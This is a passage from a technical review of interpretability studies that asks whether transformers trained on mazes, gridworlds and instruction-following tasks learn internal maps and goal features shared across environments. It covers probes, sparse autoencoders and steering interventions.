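Spies and colleagues trained many transformers on loop-free mazes and studied two of the best, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. They trained on full 5×5 mazes and more sparsely connected 6×6 mazes, placed within a 7×7 grid so that every cell's token occurred in training.

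The two models encode token order differently. Stan uses learned positional embeddings, so it adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding of the token there. Terry uses rotary embeddings, which adjust attention according to the distance between tokens and add nothing to the residual stream.

The map begins to form in the first layer. At each semicolon, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's mainly attend to the token one or three places back, which are the two cells of the connection that the semicolon closes. Stan's three heads split these cells by parity. Connected cells differ by 1 in one coordinate, so one cell has an even coordinate sum and the other an odd one. One head tends to attend to the even cell and the other two mostly to the odd one, so together they pick up both cells of every connection. Terry's heads show no such clear split.

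A head multiplies the vector of the token it attends to by a learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Spies and colleagues computed what the heads write at a semicolon as

Σ a(h,c) · W_h · t_c,

summed over the heads h and the connection's two cells c. Here t_c is the vector for the cell's token, W_h the head's matrix, and a(h,c) the attention the head pays to that cell. The vectors and matrices are the same in every maze. As long as the attention finds the right two cells, the connection between (1,2) and (1,3) produces nearly the same output wherever it comes in the list and whatever the rest of the maze looks like.

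Stan's heads don't always attend to the current connection's cells. Beyond about the 100th token, they attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection. So even this simple mechanism depends partly on position.

Next, the researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream just after the first layer, with a dictionary four times as wide as the stream. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions left the models' behaviour unchanged, so the SAE had kept the information the models needed. To find the features for a particular connection, the researchers first compared mazes with and without it, but changing a connection can also change the path, which changes many unrelated features. They then trained a decision tree for each connection, a classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the active SAE features. They trained each tree on 10,000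 semicolons, half of which followed that tree's connection.

The features identified with the trees matched the heads' output, at least in Stan. When the researchers replaced a head's output with its average from mazes without a given connection, the SAE features for that connection weakened, and each head mainly affected the cells it attends to most. Replacing head outputs in Terry also had an effect, but with no clear pattern. In both models, most SAE features were more diffuse and harder to interpret than the connection features.

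### One feature or two

In Terry, a single SAE feature for each connection indicates almost perfectly whether that connection is present. Stan represents each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one generic feature that appears with all connections. The same pattern appeared in a second SAE trained on Stan, so it probably isn't an artifact of a single SAE.

Spies and colleagues suspect that the code arises because Stan does not fully separate the map from the positional information in its residual stream. This is plausible, but they analysed only one model of each kind, and the two models also have different numbers of attention heads.

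The two-part code could explain why the earlier steering attempts failed, since those models also had learned positional embeddings. A probe finds whatever direction best separates "connection" from "no connection", and this direction may mix the specific feature with the generic one. In Stan, the heads' output best matched the specific feature minus 0.6 times the generic feature. Adding 5 units of that mixture raises the specific feature by 5 but lowers the generic feature by 3. If later layers detect a connection only when both features have suitable values, the edit fails even though the probe decodes the map accurately. In Terry, a probe could find the one feature that matters, so steering with a probe direction should work there, and trying it would test this explanation directly.

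The failure may have a second cause. The 2023 probes read the map at the marker that opens the path, whereas Spies and colleagues edited features at the semicolons, which tokens in the path can attend to directly. A summary of the maze at the marker might be accurate but have little influence on the route, in which case editing it would have little effect under either code.

### Adding and removing connections

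Spies and colleagues tested whether the networks use the map by switching connection features on and off and checking whether the path changed to suit the altered maze. They ran 200 examples for each feature and counted only mazes that the network had originally solved. To add a connection, they set its feature to the highest value observed in a small dataset. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. They made each change at every semicolon, because a connection that is missing from the text has no semicolon of its own.

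In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry output a path for the altered maze. If a maze already has a route to the target, adding a connection that opens a shorter one creates a loop. The training mazes had no loops, so a network that follows the new route cannot be looking up a complete maze it saw in training. It has to combine the added connection with the rest of the map.

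Switching features on changed the route more reliably than switching them off. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Backup, described for ablations in the previous section, could also explain the difference. After a removal, the connection's two cells are still in the text, and a later head might read them there, much as hallway's adjacency head seems to. By contrast, the only evidence in the text against an added connection is that it isn't listed. The strength of the edit also mattered, as most interventions worked less well when the researchers set added features to a fixed value of 10.

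In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, although the researchers changed only the specific half of the two-part code. Removing a connection never worked, but this is weak evidence about Stan's map because the test had to start with a maze with an extra connection, and Stan already fails on mazes with more connections than it saw in training.

Writing an extra connection into the text adds four tokens, which pushes the start, target and path to later positions, where Stan's positional vectors are poorly trained or untrained. Switching on a feature adds the connection without lengthening the text. Stan sometimes solves mazes altered this way, so its later layers can handle more connections than its input format allows. Its limit on maze size seems to come at least partly from how it encodes position, and not only from how it uses the map. However, the extra connection worked in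 only 35% of cases.

### How far the reuse extends

For layouts, this evidence supports sharing at the third of the four strengths from the first section, because the same direction represents a connection in different mazes and changing it has the same kind of effect on the route. The same first-layer heads also build the feature each time, which is some evidence for the fourth. But neither study traced how later layers turn the map into a path, so that part of the computation could still rely on memorised patterns.

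The interventions are the most important evidence here, because the input represents each connection with the same tokens in every maze. Even an untrained head that happened to attend to the two cells would write a similar vector each time, but that alone would not make the vector guide the route correctly.

The features are also tied to absolute positions. A 7×7 grid has 84 possible connections, and a code like Terry's needs a separate feature for each. If the same maze moved one cell to the right, the network would have to use a different set of features. These results don't show a feature for "the way to my right is open" that works anywhere on the grid. Stan's generic feature appears with every connection, but it cannot identify which cells are connected.

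On larger mazes, jirpy had a related limit. Its densely connected training mazes covered at most 6×6 cells, and on 7×7 mazes it wrote the exact shortest path only 29.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% on 6×6 mazes. It still reached the target 98.4% of the time, mostly by passing through walls. Since jirpy could write a route towards the target without properly following the map, a network's success at reaching goals is poor evidence that it uses its map features.

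The target changed from maze to maze, so the map features served many destinations. But the objective was always to find the shortest path to a cell, so these results leave other objectives untested. The missing map in hallway suggests that the objective might affect whether a map forms. However, hallway and jirpy are separate networks, so comparing them can't show whether one network shares features across several tasks.

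The vocabulary also stayed the same across mazes. If the cells had new names or the maze were given as a picture, the first-layer heads described here would not receive the tokens they learned to combine. Testing whether maps still align would require a network that can handle new observations, such as the agents that *From Memories to Maps* (2025) placed in unfamiliar environments.

### Maze and path-finding transformers since 2024

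Transformers don't always represent a connection with a fixed feature. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes. The networks learned to represent each edge by numbers that correlate with a spectral embedding of the line graph, a second graph whose nodes are the original edges, linked if they share a node. This embedding gives each edge coordinates that depend on the structure of the whole graph, so the edge between nodes 3 and 7 can have different coordinates in different graphs. A probe for one edge in such a network might therefore transfer badly between layouts, even though the network found paths the same way in all of them.

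Language models can also contain readable maps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B grids to navigate, from 7×7 to 15×15 cells. Its general probes, trained on all the sizes together, used an activation and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. This shows that maps can be read from a model that was not trained only on mazes, but as the earlier maze models showed, changing a readable map may not be a good way to control behaviour. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map that a transformer does use to navigate Manhattan, but their model covers only one city, so it cannot show reuse across layouts.

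*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to a simple picture of reusable features. It studied a 27-million-parameter transformer that repeatedly refines its answer to a 30×30 maze and outputs the whole path as a grid. The model keeps a low-level internal state and a high-level one, which it updates less often. Linear probes could read properties such as whether the start and goal were connected, with about 90% accuracy at the final step. But removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random directions. Removing SAE features had larger effects, but the 50 highest-ranked features were no more important than 50 random ones.

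When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the low-level state with one from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step onwards. So the network used information specific to the current maze, but they could not trace this information to a small set of features.

These findings may be compatible with those from Stan and Terry. Rodrigues and Kang tested features by removing them, which was the less effective intervention in the 2024 study. Their network also receives the whole maze again at every low-level update, so it may restore the removed information. They looked at states in which the network was already working out a route, whereas Spies and colleagues edited the map just after the first layer, before most of the computation. Individual connections may be easy to isolate early on and much harder to isolate once the network has combined them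 into a path. Switching features on in the newer network would help show whether the difference comes from the network or from how it was tested.

Other recent maze studies have tested only behaviour. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026), a transformer with a two-dimensional memory perfectly predicted outcomes in selected tasks on mazes kept out of training. The paper cautions that this does not prove that each memory cell corresponds to a maze cell, and proposes probes and interventions to test this. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained a transformer to carry out depth-first search in mazes one instruction at a time, using an external memory. Because the training data spells out the search procedure and much of the state is stored outside the network, the transformer's success on new mazes would not require an internal map like Terry's.

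## Do internal maps line up across environments that look different?

The maze transformers in the previous section received the same token for a given cell in every maze, so their connection features were never tested against a change in appearance. In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan (2025) trained three-layer transformers in environments where every state has a new random code, and examined whether the networks still represent the same location in the same way.

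### Learning an environment from the input

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning from rewards by trial and error, and it normally changes a network's weights. In in-context reinforcement learning the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task from the record of experience in its input. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, taught transformers to do this by recording the learning histories of ordinary RL algorithms on many separate tasks. The transformer learned to predict each action in these histories from what came before it, by minimising

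−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards. Because the recorded behaviour gets better over time, the network can predict it accurately only by continuing the improvement.

One of their tests, Dark Room, is a 9×9 gridworld where the agent has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal. The agent sees its own coordinates, which refer to the same cells in every task. The input therefore supplies a common map, and the agent only has to find the goal. Because the map is supplied, success in Dark Room is not evidence that a network can line up environments that look different.

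In Fang and Rajan's environments, the agent sees each state as a vector of numbers, and every environment has its own set of vectors. A vector that marks the top left corner in one environment has no meaning in another. The network's input begins with a list of transitions from an exploratory phase, each recording a state, the action the agent took there, the next state and the reward. The input ends with a query state, and the network is trained to output the best action from that state. It therefore learns to choose the best action directly from the experience in its input, rather than to imitate a learner that gradually improves.

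The study used two families of environments, open 5×5 gridworlds and tree-shaped mazes with 127 states. Within each family, the codes and reward location vary, but the shape stays the same.

Memorised pairs of code and action won't help a network in a new environment, but it could succeed in two other ways. It could keep one map of the grid in its weights and use the transitions to work out which code belongs at which location. Or it could apply a general rule to the transitions, such as tracing links backwards from the reward, without placing them on a common map. Either procedure would be shared across environments, but only the first requires the same location to have a similar representation in each one.

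### How random codes can lead to a common map

The first method is possible because actions keep their meaning. If moving right leads from code u to code v, and from v to code w, the three states lie in a row in that order. Once the network has found five states in a row, it can work out their columns, because the grid is five cells wide. The actions also fix the map's orientation. Without them, the network couldn't distinguish between the eight rotated or mirrored versions of a square grid, because the links would look the same in each.

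Joining all 25 states in this way takes at least 24 of the grid's 40 links between neighbouring cells. With less experience, the network may have several fragments and no link that determines how they fit together. The maps of different environments should therefore line up better as the list of transitions grows.

Within an environment, Fang and Rajan gave nearby states more similar codes than distant ones, so the network could infer that two states are close without having seen a transition between them. Similar representations of neighbouring states are therefore weak evidence of learning, because the input codes are already similar. But codes from different environments are unrelated, so if the network represents the same location similarly in two environments, that similarity cannot come from the codes alone.

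### The evidence for alignment

Fang and Rajan compared the network's representations of states across 100 test gridworlds. As the context grew, representations of the same location in different environments became more strongly correlated than representations of different locations. A network that only traced links would not need this alignment, so the result favours a map shared across environments.

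Goal states also lined up, even though the reward was in different places. So the network has some representation of "this is the goal" that does not depend on where the goal is. It also needs the goal's location to choose a direction.

For a more precise test, the researchers trained decoders to read a state's position from activations in some gridworlds, then tested them in others. By layer 2, the error was less than one cell, while always guessing the central cell would be wrong by about 1.9 cells on average. This is the cross-task probe transfer described earlier, with each environment as a separate task. It reaches the second of the four strengths of sharing, in which the same readout works in several tasks.

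However, the held-out gridworlds were new only to the decoders. They came from the transformer's training set, so the transformer might have memorised some of their codes and learned a position for each. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result, given the correlations in the 100 test gridworlds, but the decoders' error might be larger in environments the transformer had never seen.

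### A map can be a by-product

A network can have a map-like pattern in its activations without using it to navigate. Park and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B random walks through a graph with a word assigned to each node. They averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation. The plot showed the shape of the graph. The blogger jackransome replicated the result in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* and asked whether the model uses this geometry or merely produces it.

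The map could be a by-product of attention. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one. If an attention head adds some of the previous word's vector to the current position, then over many steps each word's average vector becomes a mixture of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. Words close together in the graph end up with similar averages, so plotting the averages can recover the graph even if no later computation uses that structure.

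The same kind of mixing could produce map-like geometry within one of Fang and Rajan's gridworlds, but it would not by itself align the representations of two gridworlds, because mixtures of unrelated codes are still unrelated. Alignment across environments is therefore much better evidence of a learned map than map-like geometry in a single environment, though it doesn't show whether the map affects the agent's actions.

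*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) tested that question by intervention in a different kind of network, a recurrent agent that updates a single internal state at each step. The agent trained on thousands of 10×10 mazes, seeing only the 3×3 patch around itself. It keeps its internal state after reaching the goal, so it can use what it has learned when it tries the same maze again. In 10,000 mazes it had never seen, it reached the goal 96% of the time.

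Jin and Jia turned each path into an image and looked for the dimensions of the internal state that matched these images most closely. The ten best matches all had correlations above 0.8. Perturbing those dimensions doubled the length of paths and halved the success rate. The agent evidently needs the information there, but the result would be the same if it had a separate map for each type of maze. The appearance of walls and free cells also stayed the same. Fang and Rajan therefore have stronger evidence that a representation lines up across environments that look different, though Jin and Jia have stronger causal evidence that a representation matters.

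### Computing the angle to the goal

In the gridworlds, Fang and Rajan could also decode the angle from the query state to the goal. In an open grid, this angle is enough to choose an optimal move. If the goal is three cells to the right and one cell up, the angle is about 18° above horizontal. The closest direction is right, which is one of the best moves. This rule works for every pair of positions because moving in the closest direction reduces the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, and reducing either distance shortens the route. At exactly 45° the distances are equal and both moves are correct.

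The query token starts with only the code of the query state, so information about the goal can reach it only through attention. The researchers ablated attention to find where the network combines the query state and the goal, and found that it computes the angle in layer 2. The network thus appears to place the current state and the goal on a common map, then compute the direction between them.

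An attention ablation removes everything the attention brings in, so it cannot show which part of that information determines the action. A researcher could test this with patching, by copying the component that represents the goal's position in one gridworld into the agent's activations in another gridworld with different codes. If the agent then headed for the copied position, the map would have the same causal role in both environments, which is the third strength of sharing.

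The angle also suggests that the network doesn't compute values the way many RL methods do. A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. In an open grid, it depends on the number of steps to the goal. Fang and Rajan could decode something like value from the network, but it followed the straight-line distance to the goal instead of the true value.

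These two quantities can rank states differently. A goal four cells to the right is four steps away, and its straight-line distance is 4. A goal three cells to the right and two up is five steps away, but its straight-line distance is only about 3.6. A network that computed values should give the first state the higher value, even though the second is closer in a straight line. The apparent value signal is more likely a by-product of the map, since any network that represents two positions also contains information about the distance between them.

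In Fang and Rajan's networks, the tokens that hold remembered transitions also store intermediate results, which the query reads when choosing an action. Fang and Rajan conclude that neither of the two standard kinds of RL describes these networks well. Model-free methods learn values or habits directly from rewards, and model-based methods simulate possible steps with a model of the environment before acting.

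### Tagging the path in a tree maze

An angle would help little in the tree mazes. Each maze starts at a root and splits in two at every junction, with seven levels and 127 states in total. From any state, the agent can go back to the parent (the junction it branched from) or take the left or right branch, where these exist. Two tips on opposite sides of the root may be next to each other in a drawing of the maze, but the route between them takes 12 steps, six up to the root and six down.

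If the reward is at a tip, the agent should move left or right at only 6 of the 127 states, the junctions on the path from the root to the reward. At the other 120 non-reward states, it is on a wrong branch and should move to the parent.

Fang and Rajan found that the network uses this structure by tagging the remembered transitions on the path from the root to the reward. If the query state is on that path, the network takes the branch that continues it. Otherwise, it moves to the parent. An agent on a wrong branch can therefore reach the reward without information about its distance or direction, by moving up the tree until it meets the tagged path and then following the tags.

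Average accuracy can be misleading here. A network that always predicted "parent" would be right at 120 of 126 states (95%), but it would move up to the root and never reach the reward from there. Only accuracy at the six states on the path, or complete runs to the reward, can show that a network has learned the maze.

Both procedures work for any assignment of codes, so each is shared across environments within its family, but they have little else in common. The gridworld procedure depends on where two states lie in a plane, while the tree procedure depends on whether a transition belongs to one particular path. A decoder for the angle to the goal would have no obvious counterpart in the tree mazes, and a decoder for path tags would have none in an open grid, where many routes are equally short.

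### Two networks, two procedures

Fang and Rajan trained separate networks for grids and trees, so this contrast shows that similar networks, with similar training, develop different procedures when the environments have different shapes. It cannot show whether a single transformer would share features between grids and trees, or whether it could keep two navigation algorithms and choose the right one for each environment.

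Training one network on both families would address this. The network might keep separate angle and path-tagging procedures that share an early stage for collecting the transitions. It might instead learn a more general method that works in both grids and trees, such as tracing links back from the reward. In the second case, training on more varied environments would have increased sharing. The number of environments within each family could also matter, as a later section discusses.

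For each family, the researchers trained ten networks but analysed only one. The ten came from five random starting points at each of two settings of dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. Analysing one network is a reasonable way to find out how a successful network works, but it doesn't show how often training leads to the same procedure. Another network might have solved the gridworlds equally well without its maps lining up.

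*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) is a useful comparison, although it does not study in-context RL. It reports how accurately linear probes read an agent's current subgoal from a six-layer gridworld transformer, averaged over ten networks with different random initializations. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers, then fell near the output layer in networks that were trained for a long time. This average could hide differences between the networks, but it is better evidence of what training typically produces than a result from one selected network.

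The fixed geometry is probably a bigger limitation. Once the network has placed the codes on a 5×5 map, there are only the 600 combinations of agent and goal positions calculated earlier. A small table of moves could cover them all, and it would work in every gridworld, however unfamiliar the codes. Alignment therefore rules out a table based on the codes, but not one based on positions. The decodable angle suggests that the network computes a direction instead of looking up moves in a table, because many pairs of positions share the same angle. Leaving some pairs out of training, as described earlier, would test this more directly.

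Another test would be to add walls and see whether the agent can use its remembered transitions to find a detour, since the angle still points at the goal when a wall blocks the way. The result would show how far the shared procedure generalizes beyond the one shape the agent was trained on.

### Learning values without a common map

Other researchers have found transformers that do compute values in context. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, studied a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the usual step that turns attention scores into proportions. They proved that it can carry out several RL methods, including SARSA, which updates its estimate Q(s,a) of the value of taking action a in state s:

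Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and η sets the size of the update. If an action leads to a better outcome than estimated, the term in brackets is positive and the estimate rises.

Liang and Lai trained their transformers on randomly generated environments and found that the learned weights had the structure they had constructed by hand in their proof. The transformers also performed well on an unseen cliff-walking task, a standard gridworld in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off an edge.

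This seems to contradict Fang and Rajan, who found no sign of value-based learning, but the difference may come from the training. Liang and Lai trained their networks to imitate a teacher that performs these updates, while Fang and Rajan trained theirs only to predict the best action, without specifying a method. The first approach can show that a transformer is able to learn a value-based method, and the second can show what it learns when the training target doesn't favour one. The networks' architectures also differed, so the training target may not fully explain the results.

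Several related results also come from training that favours values. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when transformers are trained to estimate the values of states, one of the best possible solutions to the training problem supports temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes SARSA. The proof does not establish whether training will find that solution or another equally good one. In *One for All* (2026), a 30-layer transformer received 32 sampled transitions from a continuous two-dimensional space, and its predictions reproduced the shape of the true value function across that space.

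*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) went further in checking the intermediate steps. The researchers trained transformers to imitate three algorithms, including Q-learning, a value-based relative of SARSA. They compared the transformer's actions with the algorithm's, and the internal quantities and updates recovered from the transformer with the algorithm's exact ones. The trained networks did much better than random ones on every measure. But each algorithm had its own trained model, so these experiments, like Fang and Rajan's, don't show whether one network can keep several algorithms.

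A value-learning network could be just as general as one with a common map, even if probing the two gave completely different results. The SARSA rule is the same whatever codes represent the states, and it doesn't require information about a state's position, such as whether it lies in the top left corner. Position decoders might therefore fail to transfer between environments even though the network uses the same procedure in all of them, much as a probe for one edge might fail to transfer in Cohen and colleagues' graph networks.

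The two methods should differ most clearly in an environment with a new shape. A network that fits codes onto a stored 5×5 map has no place for the extra cells of a 7×7 grid, but a value-learning rule works on any set of states if the context contains enough experience and the network can perform enough updates.

A third approach builds the common structure into the network. *MapFormer* (2025) represents the agent's position separately from what the agent observes there. Each action changes the represented position in the same way in every environment, and the network combines these changes to track where the agent is. It can then reuse the same spatial structure with new observations. The approach extrapolated perfectly to nested structures longer and deeper than those in its training data. Fang and Rajan's gridworld network, by contrast, had to learn its common map from transitions and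 correct actions.

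## Do the same features serve different goals and instructions?

In the maze and gridworld studies described so far, the agent's objective was nearly always to reach one target or rewarded cell. An agent that follows instructions may have to act differently in the same room when the instruction changes. Some features it needs, such as its own location, describe the scene regardless of the instruction and could serve every goal unchanged. Other features, such as "the target is a key", describe the goal. Their values have to change with the instruction, but the network could still represent each value the same way each time.

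### Reading the room from an agent that follows instructions

Yun and colleagues trained two versions of the BabyAI transformer described in the first section. The full-view version receives the current state of the room at every step. The blindfolded version receives only the instruction, the starting layout and the actions so far, so it has to keep track of its own movements. Suppose the agent starts in column 2, row 5 (counting from the top), facing right, then moves forward twice, turns left and moves forward once. It is now in column 4, row 4, but the input doesn't include this position. Training the blindfolded version with only the starting layout proved too difficult, so half of the time the researchers also supplied the last state before the agent succeeded. In testing, the only state they supplied was the starting layout.

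The probes were two-layer networks that used the activations at an action token to reconstruct the room's state after that action. The researchers trained them on the same million runs as the transformers and tested them on 100,000 others. For the agent's location, they report how often the probe chose the correct cell out of 36, as a percentage. For objects, they report mean average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks the cells containing a given type or colour above all other cells. This metric gives each type equal weight, so the many empty cells don't dominate the score.

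These results are for the single-room level, where every instruction is to go to an object. Each figure comes from the transformer layer where the probe did best.

| What the probe reads | Repeating the first layout | Untrained network | Full view | Blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 7.4 | 10.2 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Object types, whole board | 82.2 | 24–27 | 56.6 | 64.4 |
| Object colours, whole board | 80.1 | 20–21 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
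| Object types, 3×3 cells around the agent | 39.8 | 48 | 84.4 | 75.2 |
| Object colours, 3×3 cells around the agent | 23.2 | 32 | 83.4 | 75.1 |

The clearest result is that both trained networks represent the agent's location almost perfectly. The blindfolded one must have computed it from the starting position and the moves.

The scores for the whole board are far above those of an untrained network but below the score for repeating the first layout, which is a strong baseline because little except the agent moves. So the activations at the action token lack much of the input information about distant objects. In the full-view network, this information seems to disappear in the transformer layers. A probe on the state vector before it enters those layers scored 73.0 for object types on the whole board, compared with 56.6 afterwards. For the cells around the agent, the scores were 85.5 before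 and 84.4 after. Yun and colleagues conclude that the transformer keeps the local information needed for the next action and discards the rest.

The network may discard different information depending on the instruction. If the instruction is "go to the grey key", the key's position matters even when it is far away, while a blue box matters only if it is in the way. The published scores average over all objects, so they can't show whether the network keeps information about the target and drops it for other objects. Scoring the same probes separately on target and non-target objects would show this without any new training.

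### What training with instructions changes

Yun and colleagues also trained both versions without instructions. In the full-view network, accuracy for the agent's location fell from 97.8% to 72.2%, and the score for neighbouring colours fell from 83.4 to 42.9. In the blindfolded network, location accuracy fell from 99.5% to 88.1%. The scores for colours on the whole board fell to 20.3 and 21.4, about the same as for untrained networks.

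A likely reason for the loss of types and colours is that an object's colour does not affect the correct action unless an instruction mentions it, so training without instructions does not favour preserving it. The researchers instead say that this information occurs only in the instructions, but the input also gives the type and colour of every object in the room. The drop in location accuracy is harder to explain. Perhaps precise tracking is less useful to a network that cannot tell which object is the target.

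In a further experiment, Yun and colleagues removed the room from the input. They kept one fixed layout and trained one network on actions alone and another on actions and instructions. The instructions contributed little in this setting. They raised the score for whether neighbouring cells were occupied from 87.1 to 88.1, for object types from 55.8 to 61.3, and for colours from 42.4 to 45.1. The gaps for types and colours, which the paper describes as large, are only 5.5 and 2.7 points.

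These comparisons show that instructions affect which scene features a network learns. Because they use separate networks with and without instructions, they can't show which features change when one network receives a different instruction.

The four-room level has a wider range of instructions. Its 9×9 board has lockable doors, and a single mission may require the agent to open a door and then put a key next to a ball. Probes read the agent's location with 99.7% accuracy in the full-view network and 99.0% in the blindfolded one, compared with 19.5% and 15.8% in untrained networks. Accuracy was 98.5% and 74.7% for the types of neighbouring objects, and 71.9% and 47.1% for colours. The same kinds of feature therefore form when the tasks are more complex, although the blindfolded network is noticeably worse at tracking the agent's surroundings. The researchers again trained new transformers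 and probes for this level.

The study reports no probe trained on one level or instruction and tested on another. Each probe used pooled data from all the instructions in its level. An accuracy of 97.8% still implies that the agent's location is readable under nearly all of them. The training data contained 15 combinations of colour and object as targets. If these were equally common and every error involved the same target, the probe would still be right in about two-thirds of the missions with that target. But this shows only the weakest of the four strengths of sharing, because a nonlinear joint probe can succeed without a common direction. A linear probe trained on missions to reach keys and tested on missions to reach balls would test for one. The study also changed no activations, so it doesn't show that the agent uses the location a probe reads.

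*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compares the representations of an instruction-following transformer in BabyAI with those of separate language and vision models. Similarity between models would not show whether one agent uses the same features for different instructions.

### One direction for the instruction

In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) analysed a network whose goal appears as an object in the scene. MemoryDT is a decision transformer, which learns to predict the next action in recorded runs labelled with the reward still to come (here called the return). At test time the researcher sets the return, and the network produces the actions typical of runs that earned it.

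The agent starts next to either a key or a ball, which serves as the instruction. It walks down a corridor and finds a key and a ball at the end, one on the left and one on the right. It earns a reward by going to the object that matches the instruction. On the usual route it sees the instruction only in the first frame, so later decisions depend on the transformer's access to earlier observations.

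MemoryDT represents each observation as a sum of learned vectors:

Oₜ = Σ f(i,j,c),

with one vector f(i,j,c) of 256 numbers for each object, colour or state c present at position (i,j). Positions are relative to the agent, which is always at (3,6) in its own view. The network therefore has one vector for "key at (2,6)" and another for "key at (4,2)", and nothing in the design connects them. In this task, though, both can mean that the instruction is a key. The instruction appears at (2,6) from the starting position and at (4,2) when the agent looks back from further along the corridor.

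Bloom and Bailey calculated the directions along which the vectors for keys and balls varied most across the positions where the instruction can appear. The main direction accounted for 60% of the variance and separated keys from balls at all of these positions. The network represented "the instruction is a key" in much the same way from several viewpoints.

The network had a common feature for the instruction but separate, viewpoint-specific features for the two target objects at the end of the corridor. It represented the arrangement of these targets along one direction when they were seen from the start of the corridor and along a nearly perpendicular one when they were seen from the end. Bloom and Bailey saw a slight hint of a general target feature and suspect that longer training might have produced one. They analysed the vectors that enter the network, so later layers may also combine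 the two target features into one.

### Changing the instruction inside the network

To test whether the instruction direction affects behaviour, Bloom and Bailey added decoys to the first frame. If the real instruction was a key, they added balls at (0,5) and (4,2), two positions where the agent would normally see the instruction only from elsewhere. They then let the agent reach the end of the corridor and measured the difference D between the network's scores for turning left and turning right. They compared this with the unaltered run and with one where they had really swapped the instruction:

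effect = (D_decoys − D_original) / (D_swapped − D_original).

An effect of 0 means that the decoys did nothing, and 1 means that they worked as well as a real swap. The largest effect was 0.92, and most were between 0.80 and 0.90. Single decoys had erratic effects. Some had about half the effect of the pair, as expected if the two decoys' effects add, but others had almost none. In one scene, a decoy key at (0,5) had an effect of 0.43 and one at (4,2) had an effect of only 0.03.

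The decoys shifted the activations along the instruction direction less than a real swap did, which may explain their smaller effect. Bloom and Bailey also changed the value along this direction without adding any objects. The preference for left or right varied with the value in a very similar way to how it had with decoys, which is good evidence that the decoys worked through the instruction feature. The same decoys also misled a second network with a slightly different architecture, trained on the same data. That network must have learned a similar association between those objects and the instruction, though this doesn't show that it represents the instruction along the same direction.

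The feature's effect depends on the return. The agent usually goes to the matching object when the researchers set a high return (0.892) and to the other object when they set it to 0. The correct turn therefore depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the instruction is for the key, whether the key is on the left, and whether the return is high. If all three are true, the agent should turn left. Changing any one of them reverses the correct turn, and changing a second reverses it again.

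Steering the agent from "key" to "ball" should change its turn from left to right in half of the situations and from right to left in the other half. The average effect on the probability of turning left would then be zero, even if steering changed every decision. A test of whether a goal feature is shared therefore has to compare each action with the one the new goal requires.

MemoryDT follows this rule imperfectly. With one arrangement of the targets and a high return, reversing the instruction feature did not reverse the preference. The feature may still have an effect there, because a preference for turning right is not necessarily a choice of the object on the right. In a similar situation, with the key on the left, the agent can turn right twice to look at the instruction again and then a third time to face the key.

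Bloom had earlier analysed a smaller decision transformer, with one layer and two attention heads, whose agent has to reach a goal while avoiding walls and moving obstacles. A target return of −1 means the agent should hit something, and one of about 0.9 means it should reach the goal safely. In a few example situations, disabling one head made the agent enter the goal from above when the target was −1, which it normally avoids. Disabling the other made it run into obstacles when the target was 0.9. Wall detection came mostly from the vector for the current observation, which doesn't depend on the target return. This suggests that the same scene feature serves every return, while other components change how the agent responds to it. The division isn't clean, since avoiding the goal from the left depended on the MLP instead of the first head.

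### A coarse map in a language-model agent

The agents above trained on their own gridworlds. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which receives the grid as text and chooses one move at a time. Their map probes, mentioned in the section on mazes, use the model's activations to predict what each cell contains. The researchers recorded these activations at the end of the prompt, before the model started its written reasoning, and again after the reasoning, just before the answer.

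A two-layer probe was about 70% accurate. It correctly labelled 83–99% of goal cells and 72–100% of agent cells, but it also gave these labels to neighbouring cells, so the decoded map is coarse. When the researchers kept only the most probable cell for the goal and for the agent, accuracy fell as the grids grew, but the average error stayed below two steps even on 15×15 grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

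Arghal and colleagues also describe the map as nonlinear, because a linear probe reached only 39.1% where the two-layer probe reached 75.7%. But the design of the linear probe may explain this gap. Given an activation h and coordinates x and y, it computes a score for "goal" of the form

w·h + ax + by + c,

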